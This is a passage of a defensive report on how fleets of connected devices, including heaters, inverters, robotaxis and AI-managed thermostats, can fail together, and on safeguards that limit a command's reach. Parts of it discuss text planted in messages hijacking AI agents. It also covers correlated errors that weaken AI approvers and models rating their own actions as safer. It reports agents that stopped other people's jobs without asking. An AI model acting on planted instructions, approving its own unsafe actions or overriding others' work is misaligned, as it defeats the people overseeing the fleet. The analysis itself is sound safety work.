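In the 30% case, the frequency in different regions drifted apart, and the grid might have had to run as several separate islands, which would leave it more vulnerable to the next fault. An attacker would have needed about 24 million air conditioners to cause that rise. The botnets described earlier were much smaller and consisted mostly of TV boxes, cameras and routers, which use very little power. The building operator's 10,000 heaters are also far too few to disrupt a grid of that size.

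Avoiding a system-wide blackout matters because restarting a whole grid can take days. But even when load shedding works as designed, a quarter of the load still loses power. Grid engineers can fairly call that a success, but it leaves households without heating. Huang and colleagues' result therefore suggests that the worst case is much less likely, but it doesn't show that a very large fleet would be harmless.

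Huang and colleagues' reassuring conclusion also depends on the protections working. They assumed that operators keep enough in reserve to lose any one generator or line safely, as regulators require. But they note that some past blackouts began when a badly configured protection device failed to act, leaving the grid weaker than its operators believed.

*MaDIoT 2.0*, published in 2022, considers an attacker who knows a good deal about the grid and its current condition, unlike the attacker in the earlier work, who lacked this knowledge. The researchers argue that existing protections are less reliable against the better-informed attacker. An AI agent that schedules batteries or car chargers may also learn a good deal about the grid through its ordinary work.

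Defenders can use detailed knowledge too. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, by the same researchers as *BlackIoT*, proposes setting each power station's output so that no line would overload immediately if demand suddenly changed. Route Fifty (2019) describes a test of algorithms of this kind on a small standard model of New England's grid. Running costs rose by about 6%, and the grid became more robust to an attack that raised demand by 9%. Operators would pay that extra cost every day to guard against an attack that may never happen. An official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory judged in 2019 that such attacks were unlikely but could become more likely.

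All of this work relies on simulation, and most of it assumes a criminal who infects appliances one at a time. Huang and colleagues also warned that the opportunities for attack would grow as utilities gained direct control over their customers' appliances. By July 2025, a test in California could already call on about 100,000 home batteries at once. Anyone who controls such a scheme can command the devices without building a botnet, because households have already enrolled them.

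### Solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many makers connect their inverters to an online service so that owners can see how much power they produce and the maker can install updates. If that service can also change the inverters' settings or switch them off, it is a management system in command of many small power stations.

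Losing supply affects the grid's frequency in much the same way as adding demand. Grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they may not plan for a million rooftop solar inverters failing at once. A bad command or a faulty update from a shared manufacturer could cause such a failure.

The simulations by Soltan and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues changed demand rather than supply, so they don't settle how serious this would be. The effect would depend on how much of a region's power came from one maker's inverters at that moment, and on whether the inverters would carry out the command. As with the household heaters, remote access is necessary for the harm but doesn't by itself mean a blackout would follow. The best recent evidence about a coordinated attack on solar power comes from Poland, though the attackers there targeted larger sites.

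### What the attack on Poland damaged

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, a national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. In July 2026, officials attributed the attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

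At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment in the substations that connect each site to the grid, including the controllers that let the grid company monitor and operate the site remotely. The grid company lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity, as Enercon's turbines had when they lost their satellite link in 2022. SecurityWeek reports that the attack permanently damaged some of the control devices.

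The attackers had enough access that they might also have interrupted generation. CERT Polska cites analyses that the Polish grid could have absorbed the loss of all 30 farms at the time without becoming unstable. That result is specific to those farms on that day, and may not hold for a larger number of farms or a grid already short of power.

The 30 farms resembled a fleet in some ways, although no single system managed them. They used similar equipment, and many of the devices still had their factory passwords. CERT Polska also notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. As with Mirai, shared passwords let one group attack separate machines as a single target.

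At the large heat plant, security software detected and blocked the destructive program. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That figure matches the plant's number of heating customers, so the minister probably meant them rather than a collapse of the national grid. If so, the statement is consistent with CERT Polska's finding that losing the farms never endangered the grid.

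The attackers had more success at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system. This was a physical effect, unlike the loss of a remote link. Staff began restoring the equipment about two hours later, while the attackers were still active, and the heating never failed.

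The staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake, and investigators took more than three months to find the cause. According to The Record, they succeeded only because one router had kept its logs through a factory reset. The plant's operators had repaired the damage without knowing its cause, which supports the earlier point that hijacking, misalignment and error can require the same response at the machine. But an operator who mistakes an attack for an accident may restore the equipment without removing the attacker.

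### Cars that block a city

A stalled car harms its driver and can also hold up thousands of other people. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated hackers disabling some of Manhattan's internet-connected cars. They found that a small number of disabled cars could gridlock the city and make it much harder to reach emergency services.

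The researchers explain the result using *percolation theory*, the study of when a network with blocked links stops letting anything through. When a few streets are blocked, drivers can go round them. As more streets close, the detours close too, until the network breaks into pieces. The number of closed streets can also rise faster than the number of stalled cars. Suppose each lane of a two-lane street has a 10% chance of being blocked, independently of the other. Both lanes will be blocked on 1% of such streets, closing them. If the chance doubles to 20%, 4% of the streets will be closed, four times as many.

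According to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities*, stalling a random 20% of cars in heavy traffic would bring Manhattan to a standstill. Drivers might still inch around a few blocks, but nobody could cross the city. The university calls the research team's numbers conservative.

The researchers suggest spreading cars over several separate networks, so that an intruder in any one of them can't stop enough cars to break up the street network. This follows from the percolation result, because drivers can still get through if the number of stalled cars stays low enough. Separate networks would protect less against an error in software that the cars on every network share.

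The simulation starts with the cars already disabled, so it doesn't show that anybody could gain command of a fifth of a city's traffic, which would normally include cars from many makers. Robotaxis are a smaller but more plausible fleet because a single company runs the whole fleet, and people in several cities have already seen the effects of many robotaxis stopping.

### Robotaxi stoppages as accidental tests

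On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, according to figures that Waymo gave regulators and the city's transport agency repeats in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority puts the number of cars that people had to retrieve by hand at 63 or more. (It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars.)

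Most of the cars were operating as Waymo had designed them to. A car can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

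This harm appears only in a large group of cars. Suppose 25 staff each need one minute to answer a request. A single car waits a minute, but if 800 cars send requests at once, the last waits 32 minutes and may meanwhile block another car that has already had its answer. Waymo has declined to say how many remote staff it has per car, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

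Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so they would need to ask for confirmation less often. Human approval is a common safeguard for AI agents too, and it has the same weakness if one event makes every agent ask for approval at once.

The cars hindered the emergency response. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others held up firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. A stalled robotaxi delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, much of it on hold.

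Even with central command over its fleet, Waymo didn't clear the streets quickly. It suspended service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, but the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if the company treats each car as independent.

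The robotaxis were only part of the reason the city came to a standstill. Waymo blames the traffic jams mainly on the power cut, and the transport agency acknowledges that the effects of the two are hard to separate. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday, but believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy. It also argues that the risk grows with fleet size, and wants companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow.

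The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 is closer to the common-cause failure that people fear in fleets. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of the city's roads, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). There was no citywide power cut to explain it. Some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

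Four weeks later, Baidu had not commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Without an explanation, we cannot tell whether a command, an update or a lost connection stopped the cars. China later resumed issuing permits in some cities after a safety review.

Waymo's cars have since caused trouble in San Francisco for other reasons. Some ran out of charge and blocked traffic during the Independence Day celebrations (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

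No attacker or misaligned agent is known to have caused any of these stoppages, but they show that a fleet can do harm by stopping. Stopping is usually the safest choice when one car's software can't determine how to proceed, but hundreds of cars stopping at about the same time block ambulances and tow trucks. A limit that makes each device safe by itself may therefore not make the fleet safe.

### What people can undo or do by hand

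The severity of a fleet failure depends on whether people can reverse it, and on whether they can manage without the fleet until then.

| Event | Could people reverse it? | What could they fall back on? |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat's modems, 2022 | Yes, but many customers needed a new modem | Enercon's turbines ran under their own controls |
| Destroyed US routers, 2023 | No, every router needed replacing | Mobile phones, where there was coverage |
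| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Not fully, as some controllers were beyond repair | The sites kept generating without remote control |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Yes, after a short outage | Staff restored the equipment |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2025 | Yes, and most cars drove on by themselves | Staff and emergency crews moved the rest |
| Load shedding in Huang and colleagues' simulation | Yes, once grid companies could reconnect customers | Places with protected supplies, such as hospitals |

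When devices stop working, a good fallback can matter more to the people affected than whether engineers can repair the devices. The Polish farms permanently lost equipment, but their customers noticed nothing because generation didn't depend on it. The San Francisco stoppages delayed an ambulance even though they damaged almost nothing.

Restoring a device also doesn't always undo the harm. Waymo can move a car out of the way in seconds once somebody reaches it, but that doesn't undo a patient's 40-minute delay. How long a person can safely go without a service therefore sets a stricter deadline than how long a machine takes to repair.

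A firefighter can move one stalled car and a caretaker can open one valve, but manual operation may be too slow when many devices fail together, because people have to deal with them one at a time. If a command affects 10,000 thermostats and a caretaker needs ten minutes for each, the work will take nearly 1,700 hours. Forty caretakers, one for each block, would need about 42 hours without a break, which is too long in a hard frost.

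The smaller Polish heat plant had enough people who knew how to run the equipment, and only one turbine and one water system to restore. A company that buys an AI agent partly to employ fewer caretakers saves money, but it also loses people who could go round the buildings and turn the heating back on if the agent shut it off.

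## Limiting how many devices one command can reach

Forty caretakers would need about 42 hours to turn 10,000 thermostats back on by hand. If somebody had stopped the shutdown after it reached only one of the forty blocks, they could finish in about an hour. Premise 5 is that a bad command can take effect before people can stop or undo it. That depends partly on how fast a management system lets a command spread, which the operator can choose.

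### Exposure and the time it takes to notice

Call the number of devices that a bad command reaches before somebody notices and stops it the command's *exposure*. Let *T* be the time from the first device receiving the command until the operator stops it. If a fleet of *N* devices has no limits, the command may reach all of them within minutes, and the exposure is *N*. Operators can lower it in several ways:

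- A *rate limit* allows the system to command at most *r* devices an hour, so the exposure is at most *rT*.
- *Cells* are parts of a fleet with their own keys and control service. A command sent in one cell can't reach another, so the exposure is at most the size of the largest cell, however large *T* is.
- *Staged release* sends a command to a small share of the devices and waits before going on. If the schedule has reached a share *s* of the fleet by time *T*, the exposure is *sN*.

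Suppose a maker sends a faulty setting to a million thermostats and notices the fault after six hours. If it sent the setting to all of them at once, all one million have it. Under a schedule that reaches 1% of them on the first day, 10% a day later and 100% the day after that, only 10,000 have it. The table compares this schedule with a rate limit of 5,000 devices an hour and with dividing the fleet into twenty equal cells.

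| Time until the maker stops the fault | All at once | Staged release | Rate limit | One cell of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 30 hours | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| 60 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 days | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

With staged release, a fault stopped after 23 hours affects no more thermostats than one stopped after an hour, but by 25 hours the next stage has begun and ten times as many are faulty. The wait between stages therefore has to be long enough for the fault to appear and for the maker to react.

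Some faults appear too late for a staged release to catch them. Suppose the setting stops a thermostat from working when it is below −5°C outside, and the maker releases it in September. Nothing goes wrong at any stage. On the first very cold night in December, all million thermostats fail together, just as they would have without stages. A longer wait would have helped only if it had lasted into the winter.

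Someone could also cause such a delay deliberately. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* quotes a warning that a rogue programmer at a metering company could insert code that would turn off every meter on a chosen date a year later.

Staged release can also miss harm that appears only at scale. If the faulty setting makes every thermostat switch on a 2-kilowatt heater at six in the evening, the first stage adds 20 megawatts of demand and the second brings the total to 200, which a large grid can absorb. The last stage brings it to 2,000. The early stages would reveal a fault that breaks individual thermostats, but not one that overloads something they share. To catch the second kind, the maker must measure the extra demand in the first stage, multiply it by 100, and ask the grid company whether it could cope.

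Rare faults are less of a worry. A fault that affects one thermostat in 100,000 will probably not appear among the first 10,000, but it will break only about ten in a fleet of a million.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, accidentally showed what happens when an update isn't released in stages. A program on each customer's computer, called the sensor, watches for signs of an attack, and CrowdStrike often sends it small files of new detection rules.

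In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its sensor that could use a new type of rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. Tests didn't reveal the mismatch because the test rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look up a value for it. The first four rules that customers received worked for the same reason.

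On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program that checks new rules also assumed there would be 21 values, so it approved that rule. When a customer's sensor looked for the 21st value, it read memory it should not have. The sensor runs partly in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. Macs, Linux machines and computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected.

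Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July, ten days after the outage.

Premise 5 therefore held for this fleet, even though the company reacted fairly quickly and there was no attacker. The outage had no direct physical effect because the machines were ordinary computers, but a management system that controls heaters could spread a bad command just as fast.

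CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. They went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the rule files, because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers it eventually reached, and had withdrawn it just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed.

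However, staged release had also failed to catch the original mistake. The sensor had gone through the normal release process in February with a mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values. The mismatch stayed hidden for 142 days, until a rule used the last field, much as the thermostat setting causes no trouble until December.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its rule files in stages too. A new file goes to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, and the company waits after each step to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where their computers receive these files. CrowdStrike also corrected the number of values and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it.

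In October 2024, three US and Australian government agencies recommended similar practices to all software makers in CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024). The guide adds that makers may want a way to stop a faulty release at once, automatically or by hand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) cited the CrowdStrike outage when it introduced the guide.

A company that uses AI agents could easily repeat CrowdStrike's omission. It might release every software update in stages but still let its agent send a new temperature setting to all its thermostats at once, because changing the temperature seems routine.

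### Permission for each device

Staged release limits how fast a command spreads. A management system can also check, for each device, whether the sender is allowed to command it. DJI's servers did not check this properly.

Britain's smart electricity and gas meters have such a check. Energy companies send commands to the meters through a central service, the Data Communications Company (DCC). According to the UK government's *Service Request Processing Document* (2015), before the DCC passes on a non-critical request, it looks up the meter in its records and confirms that the sender is eligible to make that request. This prevents a supplier, or an intruder with that supplier's credentials, from using such requests to reach another supplier's customers.

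The check offers no protection when the sender is authorized to command the whole fleet, as the building operator's agent is. Narrower permissions help, but someone then has to update them as the work changes.

### Cells with separate keys

Dividing a fleet into cells limits how many devices even an administrator can command, provided nobody holds the keys to more than one cell. For example, Viasat lost tens of thousands of modems in one consumer section of its satellite network, but the service it managed directly for governments and aircraft continued.

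Dividing a fleet into cells can make losing the whole fleet much less likely without reducing the average number of devices lost. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance each year of breaking into any one control service. If a single service commands a million devices, the chance of losing all of them is 10% a year. If twenty services command 50,000 devices each and the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing at least one cell rises to 88%, but the chance of losing all twenty in the same year is practically zero. The average loss is 100,000 devices a year in both cases.

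Dividing a fleet into cells replaces a rare disaster with frequent smaller losses. This helps most when serious harm begins only after the number of affected devices passes some threshold. A study that simulated stalled cars in Manhattan proposed separate networks for this reason.

The calculation assumes that the cells fail independently. They won't if they share an administrator's password or receive the same faulty update on the same day. Giving one AI agent the keys to all twenty cells puts the whole fleet back under a single authority. Using twenty copies of the agent with one key each is somewhat safer, because an outsider has to get a malicious message to every copy, but a message that hijacks one copy will probably work on the others.

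### Rate limits on meters and chargers

If somebody disconnected millions of smart meters at once, by mistake or on purpose, the sudden drop in demand could damage the electricity grid. ITPro reported that the UK government had invited GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to help design several layers of security against this.

One safeguard now in use is a rate limit. Under the Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each energy company tells the DCC how many commands of each type it expects to send in a given period, which can range from one minute to 30 days. The DCC holds back commands above that number and alerts the company. To release them, the company must investigate and then send an instruction signed with an authorised staff member's key. The DCC also sets its own limits.

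For the most sensitive commands, the limit is zero until the company sets another number, so a company that has never declared a plan to send such commands can't send any. Raising a limit takes up to 72 hours, or 24 if the company can justify the hurry, and the DCC phones a senior person at the company if the new number doesn't fit its guidance. An intruder therefore can't raise the limit and use it straight away.

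A rate limit gives less protection against a fault that takes a long time to notice. At 1,000 devices an hour, such a fault can reach a million devices in about six weeks. Limiting how many commands leave the server also doesn't control when the devices act. If the devices accept schedules, commands sent over several days may all take effect in the same minute, so the limit has to count how many devices will act at the same time.

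In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a car charger to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each receive the same command, demand rises by about 70 megawatts a minute for ten minutes instead of jumping by 700 megawatts at once. All the chargers still carry out the command, but the grid has more time to respond.

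Owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while a charger is providing certain services to the grid. The regulations also require that the maximum delay can be changed remotely. The delay may therefore give little protection against an intruder who gains that power, since they could remove it.

British law does not yet require companies that control such loads to meet any cyber security standard. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Large Load Controllers* (2026) proposes duties for any organisation that remotely controls 300 megawatts or more, equal to about 43,000 of these chargers. The department expects the law to take effect around autumn 2027 and proposes that companies meet the standard fully by the end of 2029. The building operator's 20 megawatts would be far below the threshold.

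### Whether a second copy of a model is a second party

Another safeguard is to require a second party to approve any drastic command. After the attack on Stryker, CISA recommended this for actions such as wiping devices. It stops an intruder with one stolen account, and it may stop an agent that has confused one block with forty. It fails if the approver agrees to everything, or if the person requesting approval can create the approver's account. Approvals can also pile up when many machines need them at once, as Waymo's backlog in San Francisco showed.

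A company might avoid the backlog by using a second AI agent as the approver. The cheapest choice is another copy of the same model, but that copy may miss the same things the first agent misses.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts a share *p* of bad commands and another a share *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. Both accept the same bad command with probability

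*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If one checker misses 10% of bad commands, another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of bad commands would get past both. If the worse checker also misses every bad command the better one misses, 5% would get past both, and the worse checker would catch nothing that the better one missed.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 2.9% of bad commands missed by both checkers if they share a family and 2.2% if they don't. Using different families helps slightly, but either pair misses several times as many bad commands as two independent checkers would.

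In the experiment itself, the benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted the same false statement in 9.8% of cases, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families, and with another method the mixed pairs did worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the pair was mixed. The models judged facts rather than commands to devices, and the same-family pairs were related models rather than identical copies, which would probably share even more errors.

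Adding more AI approvers doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models gave about as much information as two independent judges, and that no panel of the models it tested could exceed the equivalent of about 2.6 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found that its 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. In that study, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, a larger gap than Gorbett and colleagues found.

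More capable models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. But more capable models also make fewer errors, so two of them may still be safer than two weak models whose errors are unrelated.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a somewhat more encouraging result from an experiment on 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

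A company that asks a second copy of the model for a second opinion should at least start a new conversation for it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer when they had just taken it in the same conversation than when they saw it in a new one. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction when it had just written that code in the same conversation. Simply telling the model that it had written the code did not produce this effect.

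Approval by a second copy of the same model is not independent. It can catch an occasional slip, but it is much weaker against anything that reliably misleads the model. If both copies read the same tenant's message, text planted in it can hijack both. The operator can reduce that risk by showing the approver only the proposed command, the number of devices and the weather forecast. A fixed rule would be more independent still. For example, the management system could require a person's agreement before turning off the heating in more than one block when the forecast is below freezing.

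### Splitting the power to approve updates

A device usually accepts an update only if it carries a valid digital signature from the maker. If the maker signs everything with one key, whoever steals that key can install software on the whole fleet.

The Update Framework, a published design for update systems, divides the power to issue updates among several roles with separate keys. One role decides which keys are valid, and another approves the files. A third signs the list of current versions, and a fourth confirms that the list is up to date. The most important keys stay offline, and the maker can require several people to sign. An intruder who takes over the online server can delay updates, but can't make devices install a file that the right people never approved.

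Uptane adapts this design for vehicles. A car's main computer installs new software only if two services agree. One service authenticates the files, using keys that the maker keeps offline, and the other works online to select the files for each car. An AI agent could help run the online service without being able to introduce its own software.

Split signing doesn't help if everybody signs a faulty update in good faith. CrowdStrike sent out its own file through its normal process, so more signatures might not have helped. Split signing also doesn't cover commands that need no new software, such as telling the thermostats in the forty blocks to turn off the heating, unless the maker designs the devices to require two signatures for those as well.

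### What these limits cost

Releasing updates in stages to protect devices from a bad update also delays good ones. With the stages in the earlier example, 90% of the devices would wait two days for an urgent security fix. Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. CISA warns that attackers can study a new fix to find the flaw it corrects, then attack machines that haven't yet received the fix. The agencies let makers decide how fast to release updates, but advise them to improve their release process rather than slow it down.

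Faster detection reduces the conflict, but only for faults that show up quickly. If automatic monitoring can find and stop a fault within ten minutes, a maker can shorten the wait between stages to an hour. A bad update then still reaches only 1% of the fleet, and a good one reaches every device within two hours.

Limits can also delay recovery. With a limit of 5,000 devices an hour, an operator that has wrongly turned off 30,000 heaters needs six hours to turn them back on, which is a long time in a hard frost. The operator could exempt commands that restore heating, but an intruder or a faulty agent could then use the exemption to switch on many heaters at once and strain the grid.

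Using a variety of systems is another expensive protection. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists, including Schneier, argued that so many computers ran Microsoft's software that one attack could disable a large share of them. They compared this to a farm monoculture, where a single disease can destroy the whole crop. Critics replied that using several systems costs more and can make each one harder to protect, because staff have to learn and update all of them.

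The CrowdStrike outage partly supports both sides. Macs and Linux machines kept working, as Geer and colleagues would have expected. But more than 99% of Windows machines were also unaffected, so the shared security supplier mattered more here than the shared operating system. Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to the kind of businesses that used CrowdStrike. An organisation that bought both Windows machines and Macs for variety might still have lost the computers it needed most.

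A building operator that buys thermostats from four makers faces the same trade-off as with cells. It has four management systems to secure and a higher chance that at least one will fail, but a single failure affects only a quarter of the buildings. The trade-off is worthwhile if losing all the heating at once would be much worse than losing a quarter of it four times.

Some variety takes almost no effort to add. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine copies of a model had to share out eight jobs. Giving each copy a different number in its instructions raised the average number of completed jobs from 6 to 7.25 with one model, Sol, and from about 5 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine the same number did not produce this improvement. Like the random delay in car chargers, the different numbers apparently kept the copies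 from all making the same choice. They did not help with a third model, Haiku, which chose the same option in every condition.

Separate agents can also do a worse job than a single one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where several people wanted something from a limited shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The separate agents got worse results for the group in all four settings.

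The gap between a single agent and a team was largest for the computing budget. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, and a team achieved 30%. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four to sixteen members. Some models' agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. The gap was smaller in a queue of software changes, where the team reached 81% and the single agent 92%.

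A fleet with one agent per cell could have a similar problem if the cells share something scarce. Suppose the forty blocks share a limited power supply and each has its own heating agent. On a cold morning, every agent tries to warm its own tenants first, and a block with elderly residents may get no more power than an empty office. But the agents in the study served people with different wishes, so the gap may be smaller when one operator sets a common goal. The operator could also give each block a fixed share of the power, but then a cold block couldn't use power that a warm one doesn't need.

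Paliskara and colleagues found remedies that didn't require going back to a single agent, though no one remedy worked everywhere. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. With the computing budget, adding a team lead improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice and couldn't change other agents' jobs.

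The last result suggests that the operator of a divided fleet can coordinate its cells without giving any one agent control of them all. A lead agent that only advises could tell the forty heating agents which blocks need power most, while each agent would still control only its own block. A hijacked lead could give all forty the same bad advice, so each agent, or its management system, would need to be able to reject it.

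## Limits inside the device and on the agent

The management system enforces staged release, cells and rate limits, so an intruder who controls it may be able to switch them off, and so might an agent with an administrator's login. A limit inside each thermostat would still hold. A company can also restrict the agent, so that it can do less with its login if it is hijacked or makes a mistake.

### Interlocks

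An *interlock* is a limit that a device enforces on itself and that remote commands can't override. In a microwave oven, for example, opening the door cuts the power to the part that produces the microwaves, whatever the settings on the control panel. For the building operator, the most useful interlock would be a minimum temperature of perhaps 7°C in every thermostat. The agent could still send "off" to all forty blocks in a hard frost, but the heating would come back on before the pipes froze.

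Some limits are built into the device's hardware. A heater with a 2-kilowatt element can't draw 4 kilowatts, whatever command it receives. A thermal fuse melts and breaks the circuit if the heater gets too hot, and a closed shutter blocks a camera's view even if an intruder controls all its software.

If a thermostat's minimum temperature exists only in software that the maker updates remotely, the minimum stops a bad command but not a bad update, which could remove it. To stop both, the maker has to put the minimum in a separate circuit or in memory that the device can't rewrite. But then the maker can't correct its own mistakes remotely. If it sets the minimum at 17°C instead of 7°C, somebody has to visit every thermostat to fix it.

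### When switching off is dangerous

A *safe state* is the condition a device falls back to when it detects a fault or loses contact with whoever commands it. Switching off can be the most dangerous thing a device does, even though it is the obvious choice of safe state.

| Device | What switching off can do | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Heater in a hard frost | Let the pipes freeze and burst | Hold a low, steady temperature |
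| Car on a motorway | Leave it without power in front of fast traffic | Keep the steering and brakes working, slow down and stop off the road |
| Ventilator | Stop the breathing of a patient who depends on it | Keep the last settings a clinician chose, ignore remote commands and sound an alarm |

The right choice also depends on who and what is nearby. A ventilator's alarm helps only if somebody is there to take over by hand. A single stopped robotaxi may be safe, but the San Francisco power cut showed that hundreds stopping together can block ambulances.

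Agility Robotics faced this problem with Digit 5, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories that it announced in September 2026. According to *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot uses AI and several types of sensor to watch for people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. The company's chief technology officer said the response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. A two-legged machine could fall on somebody if it lost power, so sitting makes sense.

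Many workplaces still keep their robots in cages, with elaborate procedures for locking them and shutting them down. A cage is cruder than Digit's safety function, but it doesn't have to recognise a person correctly. Digit's safety function counts as an interlock only if no remote command or update can switch it off, and Pearl doesn't mention whether one can.

### Local control and recovery

Enercon's turbines kept generating without their satellite link because their own controls could run them. Many household products can't run without a connection. During an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds couldn't change the mattress temperature. Eight Sleep then added Bluetooth control from a phone. A thermostat could keep working offline with just a schedule stored in the device and a dial on the wall.

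A dial still leaves forty caretakers with 42 hours of work if the agent turns off all 10,000 thermostats. Commands that expire would be much faster to undo. Each thermostat could obey a remote command for two hours and then return to its own schedule unless the management system renewed the command. The operator could then bring the heating back on everywhere within two hours, without reaching any thermostat, by stopping the renewals, if necessary by unplugging the management system. Like Britain's car chargers, each thermostat should wait a random time before returning to its schedule, so that the heaters don't all start together.

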